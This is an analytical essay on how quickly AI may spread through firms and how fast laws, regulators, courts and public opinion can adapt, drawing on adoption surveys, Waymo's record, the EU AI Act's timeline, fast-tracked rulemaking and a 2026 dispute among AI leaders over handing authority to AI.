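In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was working. At first, many owners kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine with a large electric motor, which saved a little fuel. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-storey buildings. As Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to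 the US Senate, only manufacturers willing to redesign their factories could do this. Owners whose steam-era buildings were still sound had little reason to hurry. David estimated that the spread of these motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations opened.

Adoption has sped up since then. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was about four years shorter for each decade later the technology was invented. The lag covers only the time until a country first used a technology, so widespread use took longer. The lag can't keep shrinking at that rate, because it would eventually fall below zero, but the trend is a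 reason to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did. AI also reaches customers through phones, computers and networks they already have.

Households can adopt AI software especially quickly, because one person can start using a chatbot without reorganising anything or consulting a lawyer. Physical products take longer to adopt. Americans own nearly 300 million cars and trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all with self-driving models at that rate would take about 18 years.

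### AI at work in late 2026

Survey estimates of the share of companies using AI range from a quarter to almost nine-tenths. The lowest is from the US Census Bureau, reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents the annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. The bank Goldman Sachs surveyed people who had been through its training programme for small businesses, as reported in *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026). The polling company Gallup surveyed employees instead of companies for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026).

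| Survey | Who answered | Using AI | Depth or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US employers of all sizes | 25% | Over 60% in computing and publishing |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives | 69% | Nine in ten saw no effect on jobs or productivity in three years |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Almost 90% | 37% report any gain in profit |
| Goldman Sachs | 2,473 small-business owners | 86% | 15% have fully integrated it |
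| Gallup | US employees | 53% at least a few times a year | 16% use it daily |

The Census figure is low partly because it counts every employer equally, and most employers are tiny. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 41% of companies with 250 or more staff used AI by October, up from around 30% in February. Among companies with one to four staff, the figure was 23%. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, so older figures aren't comparable. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", because an executive order renamed AI, but the question still covers ordinary AI tools.

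Adoption, at 25%, is 2.3 percentage points higher than companies had predicted six months earlier. Much of the use is light, though. The executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, and Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, call adoption in American firms "widespread but shallow".

McKinsey's survey found the same problem that the insurance company had. About 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but the share whose organisations made more profit from it was 37%, the same as a year earlier, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* reports that only 6% of respondents work at organisations that owe at least 5% of their profit to AI and call its effect significant. Those organisations redesign whole processes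 more often than others. This fits the history of electric motors, but well-run companies may simply be better both at redesigning processes and at profiting from AI.

### Fast-growing revenue and slow-growing productivity

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of this would suggest. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, to $105 billion on You and Bye's estimate. But the effect on the wider economy has been small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Data centre spending is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of the increase went on imports. Furman sees signs of productivity gains from AI but calls them "debatable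 and not large".

Both can be true because $105 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP. Even if every customer were American and each dollar spent on AI produced two dollars of extra output, GDP would rise by about 0.6%, which ordinary revisions to the statistics could hide.

Revenue also measures what customers pay, not what they gain. If a bank spends $1 million on AI and produces the same services with the same staff, GDP doesn't change, because the bank's costs rise by as much as the AI company's sales. GDP rises only if the bank produces more, or if the employees it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

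Furman divides companies into three groups, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some have become less productive because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but aren't yet getting results. Most haven't used it seriously. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If that 10% became 15% more productive while another 20% of companies became 3% less productive, productivity across the whole economy would rise by only 0.9%.

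Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because productivity dips while companies reorganise and rises afterwards. They disagree about whether the rise has started. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks it has, because US productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Alex Imas also came to see signs of AI in the national figures in March 2026, after a large upward revision (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). But Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

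Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but it can rise temporarily when people and machines work harder. Sceptics can also point to a measure that corrects for this and for the amount of equipment, which grew by only 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. One year of this measure is noisy, so it is better evidence that a boom has not yet happened than that one is not about to start.

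Even a lasting improvement in productivity growth might look modest. Chad Syverson calculates in the Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* that if productivity grew by 2.2% a year, GDP per person after a decade would be 7% higher than with the 1.5% growth of the 2010s. Productivity grew faster than 2.2% a year during the boom of 1995–2004.

AI companies need much faster adoption. The economist Jared Bernstein puts the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and thinks it needs $2–3 trillion to justify its investments, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. If customers take decades to reorganise, investors may stop paying for new chips long before then, which would also slow AI research.

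### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, comes closer to replacing a whole worker than to giving a worker a tool. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the public in 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is roughly one in 10,000 of the trips Americans make.

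Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, even though the company did the analysis itself. The evidence is weaker for freeways, which Waymo opened to the public only in November 2025.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had entered an area closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while city rides continued. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*,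 2026).

Waymo's cars all run similar software, so a mistake by one car is evidence that the others could make it too. By contrast, no state would take every human driver off the freeway because a few had ignored a closure. Shared software also lets a single update correct Waymo's whole fleet. Companies that replaced many employees with copies of one AI would likewise have faults that were widespread but quick to repair.

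Part of the delay in adopting Waymo's cars came from the technology, since a car that misreads a roadworks closure can't yet match a careful driver in every situation. Waymo's history therefore doesn't show how long adoption takes once a machine can do the whole job. AGI would presumably handle the closure, but Waymo would still have to build the cars and get permission to run them.

### AI as normal technology

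In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread much as earlier inventions did. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Even if AI companies release a better model every few months, hospitals and banks can't reorganise themselves that often, and they have good reasons to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

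Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. They think many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, ignore the obstacles and expect superintelligence to remove them. They think defenders of the status quo make the opposite mistake of treating existing institutions as fixed and expecting technology to fit around them.

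Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They treat that pace as something people can change. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want researchers to ask how testing could become faster. They also want governments to put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm from AI.

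Software companies are their best current evidence, because they face few legal obstacles and have staff who like new tools. AI writes nearly all the code at many of these companies, but Narayanan observes that they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in most office jobs, with companies handing over any work that somebody can specify as a task and people keeping the essential work in between, which is hard to write down. Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it helps people stay in control.

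### Hiring AI instead of installing it

The case for faster adoption is that AGI could do the work in between too, which is also cognitive. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in companies, governments and armies within 20 years.

A company can hire an accountant who works from home and get useful work from them within weeks. The accountant learns the company's software, asks colleagues when something is unclear and adapts to the company's habits. AGI could do the same, and once one copy had learned the company's systems, the others could share what it knew. The company wouldn't need to redesign itself first, the way factory owners had to redesign their factories for electric motors.

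AGI could also do much of the redesign, because connecting old databases, cleaning up records and writing procedures are cognitive tasks. McKinsey's survey shows early signs of this, with 32% of respondents saying that their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. But even if an AI could draft a new way of working in an afternoon, the departments involved may take months to accept it.

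New companies could avoid that wait. A company run largely by AI would have no old database and no departments to persuade, and could copy a whole team as easily as a file. If it started with 0.1% of a market and tripled its share every year, it would pass half the market in under six years, even if its established rivals changed nothing.

Such a company would still need licences, insurance, a bank account and somebody customers could sue. It would also need a lot of computing power, which will probably be scarce in the first years after AGI. Such companies would therefore probably displace existing ones fastest in businesses such as software, marketing and bookkeeping, where customers can switch supplier in a day. Displacement would be much slower in hospitals, schools and electricity networks, which governments regulate closely and few customers can leave.

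### Evidence that would decide it

The disagreement is over why people still do the work between tasks. Better AI should take over this work if people do it because AI is bad at it, but would make less difference if they do it because organisations insist on a person. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement could make his framework wrong, but doubts that any single laboratory milestone would put everyone out of work.

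Researchers could follow the same companies through several generations of AI to see whether gains are limited mainly by AI's ability or by how companies are organised. Ability is the main limit if companies gain more with each new model without reorganising, and organisation is the main limit if the gains stay with companies that redesign their processes. In McKinsey's data, the share of companies gaining anything from AI stayed at 37% over a year in which AI improved greatly, which so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisation is the main limit. However, this measure would miss larger gains at companies that were already benefiting.

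Tests of open-ended work would help too. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. If agents began to pass such tests reliably, it would be harder to argue that people must do the unspecified part of a job.

The most direct evidence of displacement would be new companies with very few employees taking customers from established ones. This would appear late in national statistics. Furman expects AI to raise productivity growth to about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict. Growth near his figure wouldn't rule out a faster takeover, because a company that triples its share every year could still have less than 3% of its market after three years.

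## Laws, regulators, courts and treaties

Many other processes include a wait for government approval. A chip factory needs an environmental permit, a drug needs a regulator's approval, and Waymo needs California's permission to run its cars on the state's freeways. The more AGI shortened the technical work, the larger the share of the total time these approvals would take. Government procedures also determine how soon a country can respond when a new technology starts to cause harm.

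Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), he gives two reasons for it. Lawmakers write rules for existing technology, so the rules go out of date as the technology changes. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower at updating them.

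AGI could speed up both technological development and the institutions that govern it, because much of the work of governing is cognitive too. Whether the gap between them would widen depends on how much of each delay is time spent thinking.

### How long the procedures take

The figures for rules, environmental reviews and appeals are American.

| Process | Usual time or typical case | Fast case | Slow case |
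|---|---|---|---|
| Major law | 2 years 2 months (US CHIPS Act) | 8 days (US CARES Act, 2020) | 4 years 3 months (EU data protection law) |
| Federal rule | 1 to 4 years, depending on the measure | Days or weeks (emergency rules) | Nearly 14 years |
| Environmental impact statement | 2.2 years | Under a year | 13 to 14 years |
| Lawsuits and appeals | 4.2 years (environmental statements) | 10 weeks (vaccine rule for employers, 2021–22) | Nearly 14 years from verdict to final ruling (Exxon Valdez oil spill) |
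| Treaty, from signing to taking effect | 4 years 3 months (chemical weapons) | 9 weeks (partial nuclear test ban, 1963) | Still not in effect after 30 years (full test ban) |
| US constitutional amendment, once Congress proposes it | Under 4 years for all but one | 100 days (voting age, 1971) | 202 years (congressional pay) |
| Time between elections | 2, 4 or 6 years for US national offices | Six weeks' notice (UK, 2024) | 6 years (US senators) |

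Estimates of how long US federal rules take differ so much partly because researchers start counting at different points. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, followed 16 rules from the start of an agency's work and found an average of about four years. A study by the campaign group Public Citizen, cited in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda. It found about 2.5 years for rules with large economic effects, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, which disputes that rulemaking is slow, counts from the first public notice and gives a median of 401 days.

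If all three are roughly right, agencies spend more time on a typical major rule before publishing a proposal than after. This inference is rough because the studies cover different rules and a few very slow rules raise an average more than a median. GAO also found that agencies had little data on how long each requirement took.

Environmental impact statements are the most detailed environmental reviews that American agencies carry out before approving a project, and about 99% of reviews take a shorter form. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) found that the median time to complete a statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 in 2024. Opponents can then sue, and lawsuits over a statement take 4.2 years on average, according to a memo from the House Natural Resources Committee (2025), which thinks the law behind these reviews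 is too burdensome.

### Thinking, waiting and agreeing

Part of the time it takes to pass a law, issue a regulation, decide a court case or conclude a treaty goes to drafting and analysis, which AI could shorten. Part goes to waiting periods required by law, such as notice periods, which lawmakers could change. The rest goes to bargaining and obtaining consent, which are the purpose of the procedure.

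Suppose a federal rule takes 30 months. Officials spend 20 of them studying the problem, writing the rule and reading comments. The public gets two months to comment, and the finished rule waits another two before taking effect. Officials spend the remaining six getting other departments, the White House and the agency's own leaders to agree. If AI did all the drafting and analysis instantly, the rule would take 10 months. If Congress also abolished both two-month periods, it would take six. After that, the agency could go faster only by persuading people sooner or consulting fewer of them.

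US federal law generally requires a 60-day delay before a major rule takes effect, which gives Congress time to reject it. The health department sometimes started the 60 days before a rule was officially published, and GAO found that this left Congress less time to consider those rules.

Government decisions often take longer than the legal minimum. After finishing an environmental impact statement, an agency must wait at least 30 days before making its decision, but the median wait is 2.8 months. The Council on Environmental Quality concludes that something other than the legal requirement causes the delay.

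Shortening terms of office would change who governs and how often voters can remove them. Many parliamentary countries can call an early election, but the United States can't call one for Congress or the president.

Appeals happen one after another, because a higher court usually waits for the lower court's ruling. A federal agency approved a new oil railway in Utah in December 2021, an appeals court overturned the approval in 2023, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2025. AI could write the briefs in minutes, but both sides would still need time to answer each other, and the judges would need time to decide. Courts can move much faster when they must, as when the Supreme Court blocked a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers ten weeks after the government issued it.

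Lack of consent can hold up a treaty even after its text is finished. The full nuclear test ban treaty has had a final text since 1996, but it can't take effect until 44 named countries have all ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, haven't, and better drafting wouldn't change that. Governments can move quickly once they agree. Negotiators settled the text of the 1963 partial test ban in under two weeks, though that followed five years of failed talks.

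Constitutional amendments can also pass quickly when enough legislators agree. The states have ratified all but one of the successful American amendments within four years, but Congress hasn't proposed one since 1978 because two-thirds of each house has to agree first. In March 2025, Germany amended its constitution in under three weeks to allow more borrowing for defence, because enough of its parties supported the change.

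The US courts have also struggled to agree on their own rules for AI. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are close to shelving the project, partly because participants can't agree on how to define AI or how much work to impose on lawyers.

Some of this slowness is useful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, as writing that if the government had had to decide in 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Dean Ball, the OpenAI policy writer, told Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because people are supposed to want something before the government does it. Ball's argument works best when harm builds up slowly enough for people to notice it.

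### The EU AI Act and the models it regulates

The European Union's AI Act is the first comprehensive law on AI, and AI changed a great deal while lawmakers wrote it.

| Date | The law | AI at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3, from 2020, writes fluent but unreliable text |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | ChatGPT is a week old |
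| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position | GPT-4 is three months old |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI previews its first reasoning model a month later |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans apply | Anthropic launches its coding tool, Claude Code |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules | Claude can write code alone for hours |
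| June 2026 | The postponement becomes law | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code |
| August 2026 | Original date for the high-risk rules | |
| December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher: during 2027 |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI inside products | |

The high-risk rules are the core of the Act. They cover uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. They were originally due to apply a little over five years after the Act was proposed. The new dates are about six and a half and seven and a quarter years after the proposal.

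The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, because few people outside the field had used one. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations. This supports Marchant's point that laws describe the technology of their time, but it also counts in favour of a slow procedure. If the Act had passed within a year, it would have lacked these rules, and the EU would have needed a second law.

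The postponement took just over seven months to pass, compared with more than three years for the original law. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) dates the political deal to 7 May, Parliament's vote to 16 June and the final approval by national governments to 29 June.

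A fixed deadline and broad agreement helped the EU postpone its high-risk AI rules, which would otherwise have applied on 2 August. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* reports that Parliament's committees backed the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, and that lawmakers wanted to wait until the necessary technical standards were ready. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that industry and governments doubted whether companies and regulators could comply in time. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the original date practically impossible to meet.

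The main delay to the EU AI Act in 2026 came after the politicians had finished, when experts still had to turn its general requirements into standards that an engineer could follow. AI could help a great deal with that work, but companies and regulators would still have to agree on the result. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes to it are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only gave itself more time.

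The same law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban applies from December 2026, only about five months after governments approved it, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. A ban on one kind of product needs much less technical detail than duties for every company that sorts job applications by computer.

### When governments act in days

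The United States passed its largest economic rescue law, the CARES Act, in eight days. Senate leaders published a draft on 19 March 2020, the Senate passed the bill by 96 votes to 0, and the president signed it on 27 March. It provided about $2.2 trillion, including loans that small businesses wouldn't have to repay if they kept paying their staff. Businesses could apply for these loans a week after the signing.

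This was possible partly because both parties saw the same emergency and wanted to give out money, which meets less resistance than taking it away. The loans also extended an existing programme and went through banks that already knew many of the borrowers, and Congress let the agency that ran the scheme issue rules without asking for comments first. The emergency approval of COVID-19 vaccines likewise relied on a power Congress had created years earlier.

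Rules issued quickly during the pandemic often lacked information on their economic effects. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined major rules that agencies issued between 2013 and January 2025 without publishing a proposal first. Agencies issued 3 to 10 of these a year before the pandemic and 45 in 2020. Only 33% of the rules responding to COVID-19 included information on their economic effects, compared with 93% of the fast-tracked rules from before the emergency. None of the 30 rules for the small-business loans included it.

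Some of the money went to the wrong people. In 2023, the inspector general of the agency that ran the program estimated that about $64 billion of the loans, roughly 8% of the total, might have been fraudulent. The agency disputed the estimate.

Agencies asked for comments on almost all of the fast-tracked rules after issuing them. But 64 of the 116 interim rules that GAO reviewed never led to a final version, so nobody outside the agencies could easily tell whether the comments had made any difference. Some of the 64 probably covered temporary programmes that had already closed.

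The number of fast-tracked rules fell back to its usual range after the pandemic, which is encouraging evidence that agencies can give up emergency habits. However, GAO notes that an April 2025 presidential memorandum told agencies to use the exception that allows fast-tracking to repeal regulations without public comment, where the law allows it.

Governments can repeal rules much faster than they write them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Rules Took Years to Craft…* includes a rule protecting streams from mining that took more than seven years to write. Congress and a new president repealed it about two months after the agency finished it. Faster drafting would matter less if each new government could remove its predecessor's rules in weeks.

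### AI in government work

The clearest gains so far are in reading public comments. The British government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. If each response took three minutes, sorting them by hand would have taken 2,500 hours.

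The announcement also reports that the tool agreed with at least one of two groups of human experts about 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The higher figure partly reflects that matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that Consult scored 0.76 out of 1 for accuracy in a separate test on a Scottish consultation. Experts reading every response during those 22 hours would have had about a second and a half for each, so they can't have checked most of them closely, though the team did read the responses from major organisations in full.

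Planners in Cambridge used another tool to cut the analysis of one set of consultation responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the British ministry for housing and local government (MHCLG). That is about 70 times faster, but it saves roughly two and a half working days in a process that takes years.

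The British transport department says its own tool has saved roughly 15,000 hours compared with having people analyse every response rigorously. The department might not have done that much analysis without the tool. Highways Magazine also quotes the department's warning that accuracy is hard to measure because experts legitimately disagree about what a comment means.

American officials have gone further and used AI to draft rules. Staff at the US Department of Transportation told ProPublica that a demonstrator had said Google's Gemini could produce a proposed rule in minutes. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), which republished the story, reports that the department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We want good enough" and said a draft shouldn't take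 more than 20 minutes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

Using AI to draft rules faster could cause delays later. Courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that judges often check a rule closely for errors of fact and logic. If an agency saved a year on drafting and then lost a three-year lawsuit over a mistake, it would have to start again. Agencies must also answer significant objections, and a company that once sent ten pages of comments could use AI to send a thousand. If both sides used AI this way, the analysis could require so much computing that the process would be little faster than before.

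### Deciding in advance

Governments can also save time by agreeing on a response before they need it. American stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% during the day, which happened four times in March 2020. Some unemployment benefits are also extended automatically in states where unemployment passes a set level.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra safeguards, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold weakens as software improves because the number stays the same. If software efficiency triples every year, then after two years a developer could use a ninth of the computing power to match a model that had just reached the threshold, and the presumption wouldn't apply. The Commission can change the number without a new law, but someone first has to notice that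 it needs changing.

A threshold based on what AI can do would be harder to avoid than one based on share prices, but also harder to measure. Share prices are public and exact, whereas Anthropic has struggled to tell whether its AI has reached the threshold in its own safety policy.

**Emergency powers** let governments act at once, but governments also decide what counts as an emergency. In January 2025 President Trump declared an energy emergency, although the United States was already producing more oil and gas than any other country ever had. The Department of the Interior then used emergency procedures to cut environmental assessments, which normally take up to a year, to about 14 days. Full impact statements were to take 28 days. The shorter assessments leave out public comment, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

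Soraghan (2026), in *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, found signs that permitting had sped up. After staff finished their environmental review, the federal energy regulator took 102 days to approve gas pipelines, down from 178 under President Biden, though the difference from earlier presidents was smaller. Two agencies that both review effects on salmon also saved one project eight months by working at the same time instead of in turn.

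The department also saved time by reviewing some projects without public participation, and environmental groups have sued over nine of them. Ted Boling, a former official who worked on these reviews for decades, expects agencies to be "flying blind in court", because public comments reveal problems that a judge might otherwise find first. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling gives agencies more protection from such lawsuits, so he may be too pessimistic.

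Fast procedures can also favour whoever controls them. The same administration blocked wind projects, and Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI* concludes that not all energy producers have benefited equally. Soraghan notes that a future Democratic government could use similar methods against fossil fuels.

**Expiry dates.** A law that ends automatically makes emergency powers safer, because keeping them takes a new vote, though legislators can still vote to keep them. Britain passed its Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, with a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and most of those powers had ended by March 2022. The American Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, included 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

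### Who answers for the decision

A minister can lose office over a bad decision, and a court can order an official to explain a decision. Voters cannot remove an AI system, so an official who approves its work without understanding it weakens both checks.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that people can't challenge an American regulation over an agency's improper use of AI unless they know the agency used it. Agencies don't say which rules AI helped to write, and readers often can't tell. Legal Theory Blog summarises her argument in *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). The presumption of regularity is the courts' habit of assuming that officials did their jobs properly.

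A public dispute in November 2026 raised a larger version of the same question. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that if AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide will lead to more deaths. Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

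Other companies' leaders objected. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control" was a terrible sales pitch (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

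Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, in a reply that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He compares rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions, and argues that nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency even if the promise is true. He thinks more automation is often good for particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, but distinguishes these from governing. He also accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

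The leaders' public statements about governing are nearly the same, and the evidence that anyone at Anthropic disagrees comes from unnamed sources. Dean Ball told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them welcome it.

Amodei's distinction is much less clear for a regulation than for a car. Drafting a rule is a task, but it involves hundreds of choices about who pays, who is exempt and how much risk is acceptable. Some staff at the Department of Transportation feared that their job would become proofreading. An official who has a month to approve a rule that used to take years may sign a document that no person has really decided on, although the law still names that official as responsible.

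Agencies could reduce this risk without losing much time. They could disclose which parts of a rule AI wrote, which would close the gap Dooling describes, and have officials write down the main choices and their reasons before the AI starts drafting. Neither step would help much if the officials also relied on AI to identify the choices.

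## Learning, deliberation and the turnover of generations

An official who writes down the reasons for a rule still needs other people to read them, argue about them and make up their minds. People do these things at roughly the speed they always have. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, so a report of 400,000 words takes about 28 hours to read. A meeting in which twelve people each speak for five minutes lasts an hour, and one with a thousand such speakers would last 83 hours.

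Other human processes take years. Children in rich countries usually spend 12 or 13 years at school. Jeffrey Hall of the University of Kansas estimated in 2018 that two people need about 200 hours together to become close friends, or about two years at two hours a week. Trust in institutions can take longer, because people want to see how an institution behaves when things go wrong. A lender can't be sure that a borrower will repay a ten-year loan until the ten years are up.

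### Changed minds and new generations

A society's opinions change when individuals change their minds. They also change when older people die and younger people with different views grow up, which sociologists call cohort replacement.

The rate at which adults die and are replaced limits how fast cohort replacement can shift public opinion. If people live for about 60 years after turning 18, roughly one adult in 60 dies each year and a new 18-year-old takes their place. If the newcomers are 40 percentage points more likely to support a policy than the people who died, national support rises by two-thirds of a point a year, so a ten-point shift takes 15 years.

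Many American attitudes have changed this slowly. The University of Chicago's General Social Survey has asked Americans about their views every year or two since 1972. That year, 42% wanted public libraries to ban communist books, with support at 55% among people aged 45 or older and 25% among those aged 26 or younger. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, only a quarter of Americans wanted a ban 47 years later, but the views of each birth cohort had hardly changed. *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement* (Davis, 2010), by the survey's founder, examined 178 of its questions and found that cohort replacement was by far the strongest cause of change.

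*Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) compared opinions on 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Changes in opinion on sensitive subjects depended more on new generations replacing older ones, perhaps because people who avoid a subject rarely hear a reason to reconsider.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether individuals revise their views, using 183 questions the survey had asked the same people three times over four years. If people revise their views, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If their views are settled and their answers only fluctuate, the first two should predict the third equally well. The results were mixed but fitted settled views somewhat better.

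Four years may be too short to detect lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer-running surveys that people do change after major life events.

Same-sex marriage is the main exception to the slow pattern. In Gallup's polls, American support rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. Even if newcomers had been 50 points more supportive than the people they replaced, cohort replacement would have added only about 21 of those 43 points, so at least half of the change must have come from people changing their minds.

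The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this in the life sciences. It compared the subfields of 452 leading researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61, with similar subfields whose leading researchers were still alive.

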